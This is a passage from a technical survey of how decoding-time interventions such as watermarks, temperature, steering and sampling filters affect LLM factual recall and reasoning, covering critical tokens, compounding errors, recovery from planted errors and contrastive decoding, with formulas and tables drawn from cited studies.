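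| Decoding | Entity errors | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than top-p sampling but fell into loops more often. Factual-nucleus sampling was a compromise between accuracy and fluency. The measure may understate greedy decoding's errors, since a text that keeps repeating one sentence has fewer chances to mention people and places outside the article. The models were also from 2022 and had not been trained to follow instructions, and such models loop more readily than later ones.

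In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested how temperature affects closed-book recall in five models. For each model, they chose questions it had answered correctly at temperature 0, with 1,000 from each of three datasets. They then asked every question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models as temperature rose. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B lost less.

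A fact's breaking temperature, t_b, is the lowest temperature at which the model gets fewer than half of the ten attempts right. The researchers combined it with H, the model's initial uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, to give a robustness score:

f = (1 − H)(t_b + 1) − H/(t_b + 1), score = (f + 1)/(f + 2)

A fact with an uncertainty of 0.1 that breaks at a temperature of 1.4 scores 0.76. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also averaged 0.76, while Qwen2.5 14B averaged 0.94. Initial uncertainty was only weakly related to the breaking temperature, so a fact with low initial uncertainty can still break at a fairly low temperature.

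Numbers were the most robust type of fact in this study and people's names the least, whereas numbers and dates suffered most in Ye and colleagues' watermark test. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that numbers did well because they are short and so have fewer tokens to get wrong. Their test also limited answers to five tokens, so at a high temperature one stray word at the start could push the end of a long name past the limit. In the watermark test, an answer might contain several ranges and units, and the model often had to write other text first. The length and position of the answer may therefore matter more than whether it is a number or a name.

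The short limit also prevented the runaway outputs that caused most of the reasoning losses in La Rosa's temperature experiments. The two sets of losses are therefore hard to compare, even at the same temperature.

### Points, shares and guessing

Neither recall nor reasoning is consistently more fragile in these experiments, partly because the ranking depends on how the loss is measured. In Yang and colleagues' watermark study, Llama 2 13B lost 26 points on MMLU's sociology questions and 10 points on GSM8K, which was 37% of its original score on each. But guessing gives 25% on MMLU and close to nothing on GSM8K. The sociology loss becomes 57% if only the part of the score above guessing is counted. Vicuna 7B lost more points on sociology but a larger share of its score on GSM8K, with or without the correction for guessing.

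Other results conflict no matter how the losses are measured. When Zhang and colleagues steered a single token at the end of the prompt, MMLU scores hardly changed, while GSM8K scores fell by up to 10 points. Maraia and colleagues found that steering harmed performance more on factual subjects than on logical ones. Of two watermarks tested on the same diffusion model, one did more harm to factual recall and the other to reasoning.

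A fairer test would match recall and reasoning questions for initial accuracy and answer length, and vary whether the decisive token comes early or late in the answer. None of these studies did this. Ye and colleagues came closest by moving a question within the prompt. Their results suggest that a model can be more likely to get a date wrong when it copies the date at the end of a long answer than when it gives it immediately.

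## Why might a correct token be easier to lose than a fluent one?

At most points in a text, several next tokens would read well, but sometimes only one of them leads to the right answer. An intervention that replaces that token with another readable one can make the answer wrong without making the prose less fluent. Experiments on arithmetic support this explanation for a minority of tokens, mostly numbers. Most other tokens in a correct solution have harmless substitutes. Spelling and grammar also allow only one token at many positions, so an intervention can easily damage the prose there.

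### Many readable continuations, few correct ones

Let F be the set of next tokens that keep a text readable, and C the set that keeps it readable and also leads to a correct answer. Every token in C is also in F, so

p(C) ≤ p(F)

Ye and colleagues argue that watermarking can lose a correct token more easily than a fluent one because it selects among many fluent continuations, and often only a few of them contain the exact name or date needed.

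The inequality means that a model is never more likely to stay correct than to stay readable, but an intervention can still lower readability as much as correctness, or more. It lowers only correctness if it moves probability from correct tokens to readable wrong ones, only readability if it moves probability from readable wrong tokens to nonsense, and both equally if it moves probability from correct tokens to nonsense. In the earlier example about the train, the words-only mask lowered readability slightly more than correctness. The argument therefore also needs the premise that interventions mostly replace correct tokens with readable wrong ones.

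### When a bias overturns the right token

The margin is the gap in logits between the correct token c and its strongest rival r:

m = z(c) − z(r)

Suppose the software adds b(c) to the first logit and b(r) to the second. Under greedy choice, the rival overtakes the correct token when

b(r) − b(c) > m

A green-list watermark of strength δ makes the strongest rival overtake the correct token only if the rival is on the green list, the correct token is on the red list, and δ exceeds the gap between their scores. A weaker rival can also overtake the correct token under the same conditions, although the gap is larger.

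Under sampling there is no threshold. The rival's odds against the correct token become

p′(r)/p′(c) = exp(−m) · exp(b(r) − b(c))

so even a small bias towards the rival makes an error more likely. Earlier changes to the text can also shrink the margin before the software adds any bias at the current token.

A mask that forbids the correct token excludes it no matter how much more probable it is than the alternatives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this problem in a simpler version of their watermark, which bans every token on the red list. The ban may then block "Obama" after "Barack", even when the model assigns "Obama" a very high probability.

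### A digit and a synonym

Suppose a model is about to write a digit, and it gives the right digit a probability of 0.98, one wrong digit 0.015, and all other tokens a combined 0.005. Adding a bias of 2 to the wrong digit's logit multiplies its odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.101. Greedy decoding would still choose the right digit, because its logit was originally higher by ln(0.98/0.015), or about 4.2, which is more than the bias.

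At another position, the model is choosing between two synonyms with a probability of 0.5 each. The same bias raises the favoured one to 88%. A standard measure of how far a distribution has moved is

D = Σ p′(v) ln(p′(v)/p(v))

which gives 0.33 nats for the synonyms and 0.11 for the digit. The larger change is harmless and the smaller one creates an error in roughly one draw out of ten.

A watermark favors tokens at random, regardless of whether they are correct. If each of the two digits has an even chance of being green, the wrong digit's probability rises to 10.1% a quarter of the time, falls to 0.2% a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays near 1.5%. The average is 3.3%, more than double the original risk. When the model prefers the wrong digit, the same random biases make the right one more likely on average.

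Some evidence from real models suggests that probabilities move most where the choice of token matters least. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities in 400 reasoning traces changed when the model also received information about the answer. The largest shifts were mostly at replaceable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". The "." character appeared among both the large and the near-zero shifts, but where its probability barely changed, it was typically a decimal point. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the decoder, so it supports the example only by analogy.

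### How many tokens decide the answer?

Correct solutions can be worded in many ways, which limits the argument. Replacing "calculate" with "determine", for example, is usually harmless. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tested this by swapping tokens one at a time in correct solutions to GSM8K problems. At each position they tried the model's second and third choices and let it finish the solution greedily. They called a token critical if both swaps led to a wrong answer.

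Across five models, only 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical, or about 8 to 22 per solution. For the other tokens, at least one of the two likely substitutes still led to the right answer. Numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, numbers made up over 50% and words about a quarter.

The researchers found no consistent difference in models' confidence between critical tokens and other tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B, average confidence was 0.905 at critical tokens and 0.904 elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.525 and 0.532. A near-certain token resists a moderate bias, but these averages give no reason to think that critical tokens are near-certain more often than others.

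In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 100 wrong solutions by Llama 3 8B to problems from each of two training sets, GSM8K and MATH, and generated 64 continuations from every token. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no continuation reached the right answer and after which the success rate stayed below 5% at every later token. They found one in all 100 MATH solutions and in 99 of the GSM8K solutions. The remaining GSM8K solution partly met the definition.

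In one solution, the critical token was "owed", where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer. Both words are fluent. With the critical token banned, the model succeeded in about 30% of single attempts, and it solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

These figures exaggerate the importance of a single token, because the researchers picked the tokens for having no successful continuations. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) used random tokens as a control. It replaced tokens that the model would have been less likely to choose if the question had been worded differently, and this raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

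Numbers were less dominant in Lin and colleagues' wrong solutions. In GSM8K, they accounted for 32 of the 100 critical tokens, while words and punctuation accounted for 55. In MATH, operators were the largest group, with 31. In 65% of GSM8K solutions and 87% of MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked. In MATH, it came before the marked error more often than after it, which suggests that the model had often started on an unpromising approach before it wrote anything false.

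### Protecting the risky tokens

If sampling does most of its damage at a few positions, protecting those positions should recover much of the lost accuracy. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They define the sampling risk of a text x as

risk(x) = R(x) − Σ p(v) R(x, v)

where R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum gives the average success rate after one sampled token.

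In one problem about the price of sports gear, the model has written "So the cleats cost". It reaches the correct total of 115 if it continues with "20", but if it samples "30", it writes a plausible subtraction, "30 - 20 = 10", and ends with 105.

The researchers first examined 100 correct solutions at positions where the model's top choice was a whole number. Sampling was risky at some of these positions, usually where the model was less certain. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this risk from the model's internal activations. Their method, selective sampling, picks the model's top token where the classifier predicts high risk and samples with a min-p filter everywhere else.

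To compare methods, the researchers plotted accuracy against the variety of correct solutions over a range of temperatures and measured the area under each curve. A larger area means a better trade-off between accuracy and variety.

| Test | Min-p | Entropy-based temperature | Selective sampling | Greedy tokens at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 5% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 12% |
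| MATH prealgebra | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 39% |

The entropy-based method, which adjusts the temperature according to the model's uncertainty, did worse than min-p on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with altered names and numbers. This suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which tokens need protection.

On GSM8K, the gain came from fixing one token in twenty, which fits the idea that the damage is concentrated in a few tokens. On the MATH problems, the method fixed more than a third of the tokens, so the critical tokens were either more common or harder for the classifier to identify.

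Selective sampling also lowered perplexity, especially at high temperatures. Greedy choices lower perplexity whether or not they improve the prose, so the drop may not mean the writing was better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the protected tokens matter only for correctness.

Using greedy decoding at every step isn't a general solution. In Roush and colleagues' tests of long mathematical reasoning, it scored lowest of all the methods because 50% to 61% of its traces ended in a loop.

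### One right token or several routes

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide critical positions into locks and forks. At a lock, the context leaves one right token, such as the value after "if n ==" in a program. At a fork, more than one continuation could work. For example, a function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure.

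A low temperature works better at locks, and a higher one works better at forks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which success requires passing one fork and then three locks. A low temperature protects the locks but explores too little at the fork, while a high temperature explores more at the fork but makes errors at the locks more likely. The conflict was milder in a real model, Qwen3 30B, whose score on a programming test varied between 41.3% and 43.5% when only the temperature changed.

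Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how common the two kinds of position are, using the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and grows as probability spreads over more tokens. Qwen3 8B wrote more than a million tokens while solving AIME competition problems. About half of them had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and parts of code or mathematical expressions had the lowest. The digit in the worked example has an entropy of about 0.14, well below 0.672, if the last 0.5% of probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. The pair of synonyms has an entropy of 0.69, just above 0.672.

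The researchers then set separate temperatures for the high-entropy 20% of tokens and for the low-entropy rest. Raising the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the low-entropy tokens, where it could make the model write nonsense. Lowering it hurt more at the high-entropy tokens. Most of the damage from a higher temperature therefore seems to start where the model was nearly certain, and it affects prose as well as answers.

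In reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, updating a 32-billion-parameter model on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens raised its score by 11 points on AIME 2025 and 8 points on AIME 2024, compared with updating on all tokens. The tokens where a model chooses its line of reasoning therefore matter a great deal for learning to reason, but this result doesn't show at which tokens decoding-time interventions cause errors.

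Compressing a model by storing each weight in only 4 bits flattens its next-token distribution, somewhat like raising the temperature. According to *ReQAT* (2026), this makes the model more likely to sample a wrong token at low-entropy positions, which are mostly digits and operators, while at uncertain positions it can change which token ranks first. *ReSET* (2026) found that lowering the temperature at low-entropy positions consistently improved a compressed model's reasoning, while changing it elsewhere helped little. It also found that digits can have high entropy when the model is unsure of the whole step, so lowering the temperature only below an entropy threshold would miss some of them.

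Even when a model has several plausible ways to continue, only one may lead to the correct answer. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) describes a competition problem with essentially one workable route, which Qwen3 4B found in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. The difference between the two temperatures could easily be chance.

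### Which positions each intervention disturbs

The next table shows the effects of several interventions on the digit and the synonyms from the worked example, in rounded percentages. At the digit, the remaining 0.5% is assumed to be split equally among 1,000 nonsense tokens.

| Intervention | Right digit | Wrong digit | Nonsense | Favoured synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
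| Bias of 2 on the wrong digit or one synonym | 89.4 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 88 |
| The same with a bias of 5 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99 |
| Temperature 2 | 29.6 | 3.7 | 66.8 | 50 |
| Temperature 2, then min-p with b = 0.1 | 89.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mask that forbids the right digit or the other synonym | 0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 100 |

Additive biases mostly change wording, and they put a single correct token at risk only as their strength approaches its margin over the alternatives. This is one reason accuracy can hold up under a weak watermark and fall sharply under a strong one. Watermarks that preserve the distribution keep the wrong digit's probability at 1.5% when averaged over keys, the same as in ordinary sampling.

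Repetition penalties can be worse. If the right digit has a logit of 20 and has already appeared, but the wrong digit hasn't, a penalty of 1.2 cuts the margin in the example from 4.2 to about 0.8.

Temperature has the opposite effect. Raising it keeps two equally likely synonyms equally likely but makes the near-certain digit less likely, mostly by shifting probability to nonsense tokens. This helps explain why prose and answers usually fail together at high temperatures.

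Sampling filters can remove the nonsense and still leave the wrong digit. In the table, min-p makes the high-temperature distribution readable again, but the wrong digit remains at 11%, seven times its original probability. This row comes closest to the suspected pattern. The same effect may explain why Llama 3 8B with min-p lost accuracy at temperature 3 while its creative writing held up.

A mask has no effect at a position where it allows every likely token, but if it forbids the correct token, the model can't produce it, however probable it was. Masks can also block the steps that lead to a correct token. For example, a format that requires the answer first prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers.

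**Steering vectors** are harder to place. If the software adds the vector at the very end of the network, the rival overtakes the correct token under greedy choice when

α(s · u(r) − s · u(c)) > m

A steering vector that shifts every digit's logit equally doesn't change the odds of one digit relative to another. But engineers usually steer earlier layers, where the vector can alter the calculation or the model's choice of solution method. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these effects.

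### Prose has critical tokens too

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens that change the outcome of a text. They used GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in a response, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from it and recorded the outcome of each. For stories, the outcome was which of two given endings the model chose.

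They report the share of responses in which the likely outcome changed abruptly. They also estimate a survival rate, the chance of sampling a whole response without picking a token that strongly changes the likely outcome.

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
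| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | 27% | 0.18 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |

Stories had few abrupt changes, but their survival rate was in the same range as that of reasoning tasks. Some forks were at obvious places, such as an actress's first name, and others were at an opening bracket.

Some of this sensitivity was probably noise. With 30 continuations, the estimated share of an answer has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), used 200 or more continuations per alternative with two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. The estimated share of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly over most of a response and jumped at only a few points. This supports the view that a few tokens decide the answer, although the experiment didn't include stories.

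The risk is also different in a story, where choosing another token can change the plot without making the text less fluent. For example, "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a ..." can both lead to fluent stories. The changed ending matters only if the reader wanted the other one, so these results don't show that fluency is fragile.

Word endings are better evidence of that. Once a model has written the first half of a long medical term, usually only one continuation spells it correctly, and Wang and colleagues found that word endings are among the tokens models predict with the most confidence. A strong enough intervention corrupts these endings as it does digits. In the medical watermark study, one watermark added many spelling errors but barely lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy. Any reader can see a misspelling, and the answer is often still correct, but a wrong digit can make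 the answer wrong without the reader noticing.

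## Do small errors accumulate over a chain of reasoning?

Small errors can accumulate, but how much depends on how often the model recovers from them. If every mistake ruins the answer, an error rate of 1% per step makes most 100-step solutions fail. But large models often repair or ignore a mistake that researchers insert into their reasoning, while small models often carry it through to the answer. Errors can also accumulate in prose, so accumulation alone doesn't explain why reasoning would fail before fluency.

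### The compounding formula

Suppose a solution has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e regardless of the others, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance that every step is right is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the success rate is 90% at 10 steps, 61% at 50 and 37% at 100. Small changes in e also have a larger effect on longer chains. If an intervention raised e from 1% to 2%, success would fall from 90% to 82% over 10 steps, but from 37% to 13% over 100.

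The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), the best-known advocate of this argument, applied the formula to single tokens in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, and concluded that language models of the current type "are doomed" without a major redesign. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

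Correction changes the numbers a lot. If the model catches a share c of its errors as soon as it makes them, the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.8, a 100-step solution succeeds 82% of the time. The success rate still falls towards zero as the chain gets longer, because any error that gets past the first check is permanent.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes an alternative in which the model can also recover later. At each step it is either on track or off track, and when it is off track it has a probability r of getting back. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

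P(on track) = r/(r + e) + (e/(r + e)) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

This levels off at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. The table compares the three versions for e = 0.01.

| Steps | No correction | 80% caught at once | 4% chance of recovery at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 80% |

Miranda suggests checking which version best fits real systems, but reports no results.

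### Unequal steps and changing error rates

The simple formula assumes that every step is equally likely to contain an error, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens are far from equally risky. They separate k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the rest, which mostly follow from local grammar:

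P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

According to one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. In a 200-token solution, that would be 18 tokens. If each of those 18 failed 1% of the time and the others never did, the solution would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 13% if all 200 tokens carried the same risk.

Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted this model to data, and one of their arguments against the simple formula is weak. They argue that taking a majority vote over several solutions improves accuracy, which wouldn't happen if errors compounded uniformly. But independent errors would tend to produce many different wrong answers, so the right answer could win the vote even if only 37% of solutions reached it.

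The evidence on whether the error rate stays constant is mixed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord abandoned this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton showed that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, it would complete four-hour tasks 6% of the time at a constant failure rate, but about 20% of the time under Hamilton's estimates. Some of the decline in the failure rate may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks, since agents would tend to fail the hard ones early.

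On repetitive tasks, by contrast, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors build up faster than independent errors would.

### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested models on this kind of repetitive work by having them keep a running total. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to the total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

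Mistakes carried forward from earlier steps explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The researchers also scored each addition separately, counting it as right if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell too, so the models were making new mistakes more often as the task went on. Temperature did not affect these trends.

To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they increased the share of wrong answers in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history.

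*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect, in which the chance of failure at step t is

q(t) ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the error rate when there are no earlier errors, and c is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the error rate rises from 1% to 2.7% by step 100. The paper does not fit the formula to data. The influence of earlier errors can't reduce the share of error-free chains, because it begins only after the first error. It matters because it makes recovery harder.

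### Planting an error in the reasoning

Several experiments measure how well models recover from a mistake by inserting one into a solution and letting the model continue. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered the first step in solutions to AIME competition problems. They took a correct summary that the model had written at the end of its reasoning, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the opening of a new attempt. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. This reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 from 94.8% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3 8B from 71.4% to 37.0%.

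These are large losses, but the altered step was an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which is more misleading than a typical early error. The experiment also didn't alter later steps for comparison, so it doesn't show that the first step matters most.

In a second test, Liao and colleagues used flawed openings that a model had written, keeping only those from which two models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with these openings than without them. The largest, Qwen3 235B, was unaffected. No model solved even half of the problems, which left less room for a large drop.

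In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared different kinds of disturbance in 13 models. For each kind, each model had to complete partial solutions to 100 GSM8K word problems. The table shows accuracy with a correct partial solution and with a disturbed one.

| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Superfluous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 99% → 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 95% → 97% |
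| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 89% → 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% → 73% | 100% → 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 98% → 99% |

The paper describes the loss from wrong arithmetic in small models as 50% to 60%, but only the two smallest lost that much. Unnecessary steps never caused a loss of more than 6 points, so extra text did little harm as long as the calculation was right.

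In one problem, the researchers changed "42 + 14 = 56" to "42 + 14 = 54". GPT-4o mini halved the wrong total and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error in another problem a typo and recalculated.

How far an error spreads also depends on how difficult the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in solutions that Gemma 2 9B had got right. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of change differed between the tests, but difficulty mattered more. Numerical changes like those on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems. A small R1 model trained for reasoning was much less likely to carry errors forward.

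### Planted errors and natural ones

Models may recover more easily from a planted error than from one of their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the hidden reasoning of three R1 models. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right.

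Without planted errors, the final answer was rarely right when the reasoning had ended in a wrong result. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended in a wrong result in 17.5% of runs, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those. One likely reason is that the planted errors were mostly in problems the model could otherwise solve, while its own errors tended to be in problems too hard for it.

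*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four open-weight models mainly to their failure to detect errors as they write. But even when given the error's location, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Agents seem to recover from errors better than models working through word problems. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 54.8% of their own errors on OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps. It probably helps that agents can see the results of their actions, since a model working through a word problem gets no such feedback.

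### When errors grow and when they fade

A simplified model shows what determines whether errors grow. Suppose each step adds an error of size ε and passes on the previous error multiplied by g. After T steps, the total is

ε · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T − 1))

If g is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. After 100 steps, it reaches 100ε if g is 1 and about 138,000ε if g is 1.1.

In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues proved a more general bound of this kind in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. Instead of g, they measure how strongly each step responds to small changes in every earlier step, then add up the effects along all the paths an error could take. The bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also proved that errors fade in simple one-layer models that learn to refine an estimate step by step, because each refinement removes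 part of the previous error.

The researchers tested the bound on small language models solving graph problems in up to six steps. The bound tracked the growth in error but overestimated the error by a factor of about 8 for a Qwen model and at least 100,000 for Llama and Gemma models. The theory also treats tokens as points in a continuous space, where a change can be arbitrarily small, but replacing one digit with another is not a small change in that sense.

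A theory from September 2025 concerns disturbances in the question, not in the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, give an upper bound on how much a change to the question can alter the result after K steps:

(A · γᴷ + C · (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) × size of the change

A is the effect on the first step, γ is the share of a disturbance that each step passes on, and C is the disturbance that each step takes in again from the altered question. If γ is below 1, the contribution from A fades as the chain gets longer, while the contribution from C approaches C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8 and C = 0.1, that limit is half the size of the original change. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer chains damp a disturbance but never remove it.

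The proof doesn't fully support either half of this conclusion. The bound shrinks with length only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ), but the paper's assumptions imply that A is at most C. And an upper bound that stays above zero doesn't show that the actual disturbance stays above zero. Some of the experiments fit the idea of damping. When the researchers reworded the prompts, an R1 version of Llama 3.1 8B, which reasons at length, answered more consistently than the ordinary version on all three tests, but the two models also differ in their training.

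### From planted errors to interventions

When researchers plant an error, they insert one definite mistake and then let the model write normally. A decoding-time intervention, such as a watermark or a high temperature, instead makes many changes, most of them harmless, and stays active while the model may be correcting an error.

Planted errors can therefore show how likely a wrong step is to survive, but not how likely an intervention is to cause one. If a solution has k critical tokens, the intervention makes each one wrong with probability q, and an error survives with probability u, the chance of losing a correct answer is roughly

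1 − (1 − q · u)ᵏ

Suppose k is 15 and q is 0.5%. In *Fragile Thoughts*, wrong arithmetic reduced accuracy by about 59% of its original value in Gemma 3 4B and about 7% in GPT-5.2. Using these figures for u gives a loss of 4.3% for the small model and 0.5% for the large one. The same intervention could therefore do more harm to a small model than to a large one, even if it caused the same number of wrong steps in both.

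This calculation assumes that the intervention doesn't affect how well the model recovers from errors. That may be too optimistic, because watermarked models followed misleading openings more often in a small test by Rieff and colleagues. The attention drift that Ye and colleagues found could be one cause.

### Prose can accumulate errors too

The compounding formula also applies to prose. If each token has a probability g of starting a loop or a stretch of gibberish that the model can't escape, a text of n tokens stays readable with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. Both kinds of failure reinforce themselves, because a repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely and nonsense gives the model little sensible text to continue. This fits the larger losses that La Rosa found at high temperatures on the test with longer solutions.

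*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that some writing is more vulnerable to accumulated errors than code. It assumes that many parts of a poem depend on one another, so one early error can spoil the whole, while errors in code tend to stay local. The mathematical result depends on these assumptions, and real code doesn't always fit them, since one wrong operator can break an entire program.

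Accumulation alone is therefore no reason to expect reasoning to fail first. Reasoning and fluency could still differ in which errors persist. After a wrong sum, the next steps use the wrong number, but the error doesn't make their grammar worse. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the result as a fluent but wrong continuation. After a misspelling, the next sentence can be normal. An isolated error is therefore more likely to spoil the answer than the prose, while a loop usually spoils both.

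## When does changing the distribution improve reasoning?

Changing a model's token probabilities can improve its reasoning if the change favours correct continuations over wrong ones. To distinguish them, the methods in this section use a weaker model, the model's own layers, or the model's confidence in a whole solution. Most gains are a few points, and many of the methods lower accuracy on some tests or models. Few of the experiments measure fluency separately, but in those that do, the text mostly stayed fluent.

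### A condition for improvement

Suppose the software adds ε · b(v) to the logit of every token v, and let C be the set of next tokens that lead to a right answer. For a small strength ε, the chance of choosing a token in C changes by about

ε · p(C) · (1 − p(C)) · (average b in C − average b outside C)

with the averages weighted by the model's probabilities. If p(C) is 60% and the bias averages 1 point higher on the tokens in C, a strength of 0.1 raises the chance to about 62.4%. A watermark's bias ignores meaning, so over many keys the two averages are equal and a weak watermark neither helps nor harms. A stronger one can do harm, as in the earlier digit example.

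This gives us a rule to test, which is that a change to the distribution can improve reasoning only if it carries information about the task. Masks that rule out invalid answers and filters that remove nonsense at high temperatures fit the rule. Lowering the temperature also fits. It amounts to setting b(v) = ln p(v), so the information comes from the model's own probabilities, and it helps wherever correct tokens tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

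### Subtracting a weaker model's scores

Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022 to improve prose, runs a strong and a weak model on the same text. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to reasoning. The software first discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the strong model, then computes

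z′(v) = (1 + β) · z_strong(v) − β · z_weak(v)

This multiplies each token's probability in the strong model by (p_strong/p_weak)^β, then rescales. In the earlier train problem, suppose the strong model assigns 48% to the wrong time, "8", and 42% to the right one, "7", while the weak model assigns them 60% and 20%. With β = 0.5, the weights before rescaling are 0.43 for "8" and 0.61 for "7", so greedy decoding now picks the right answer.

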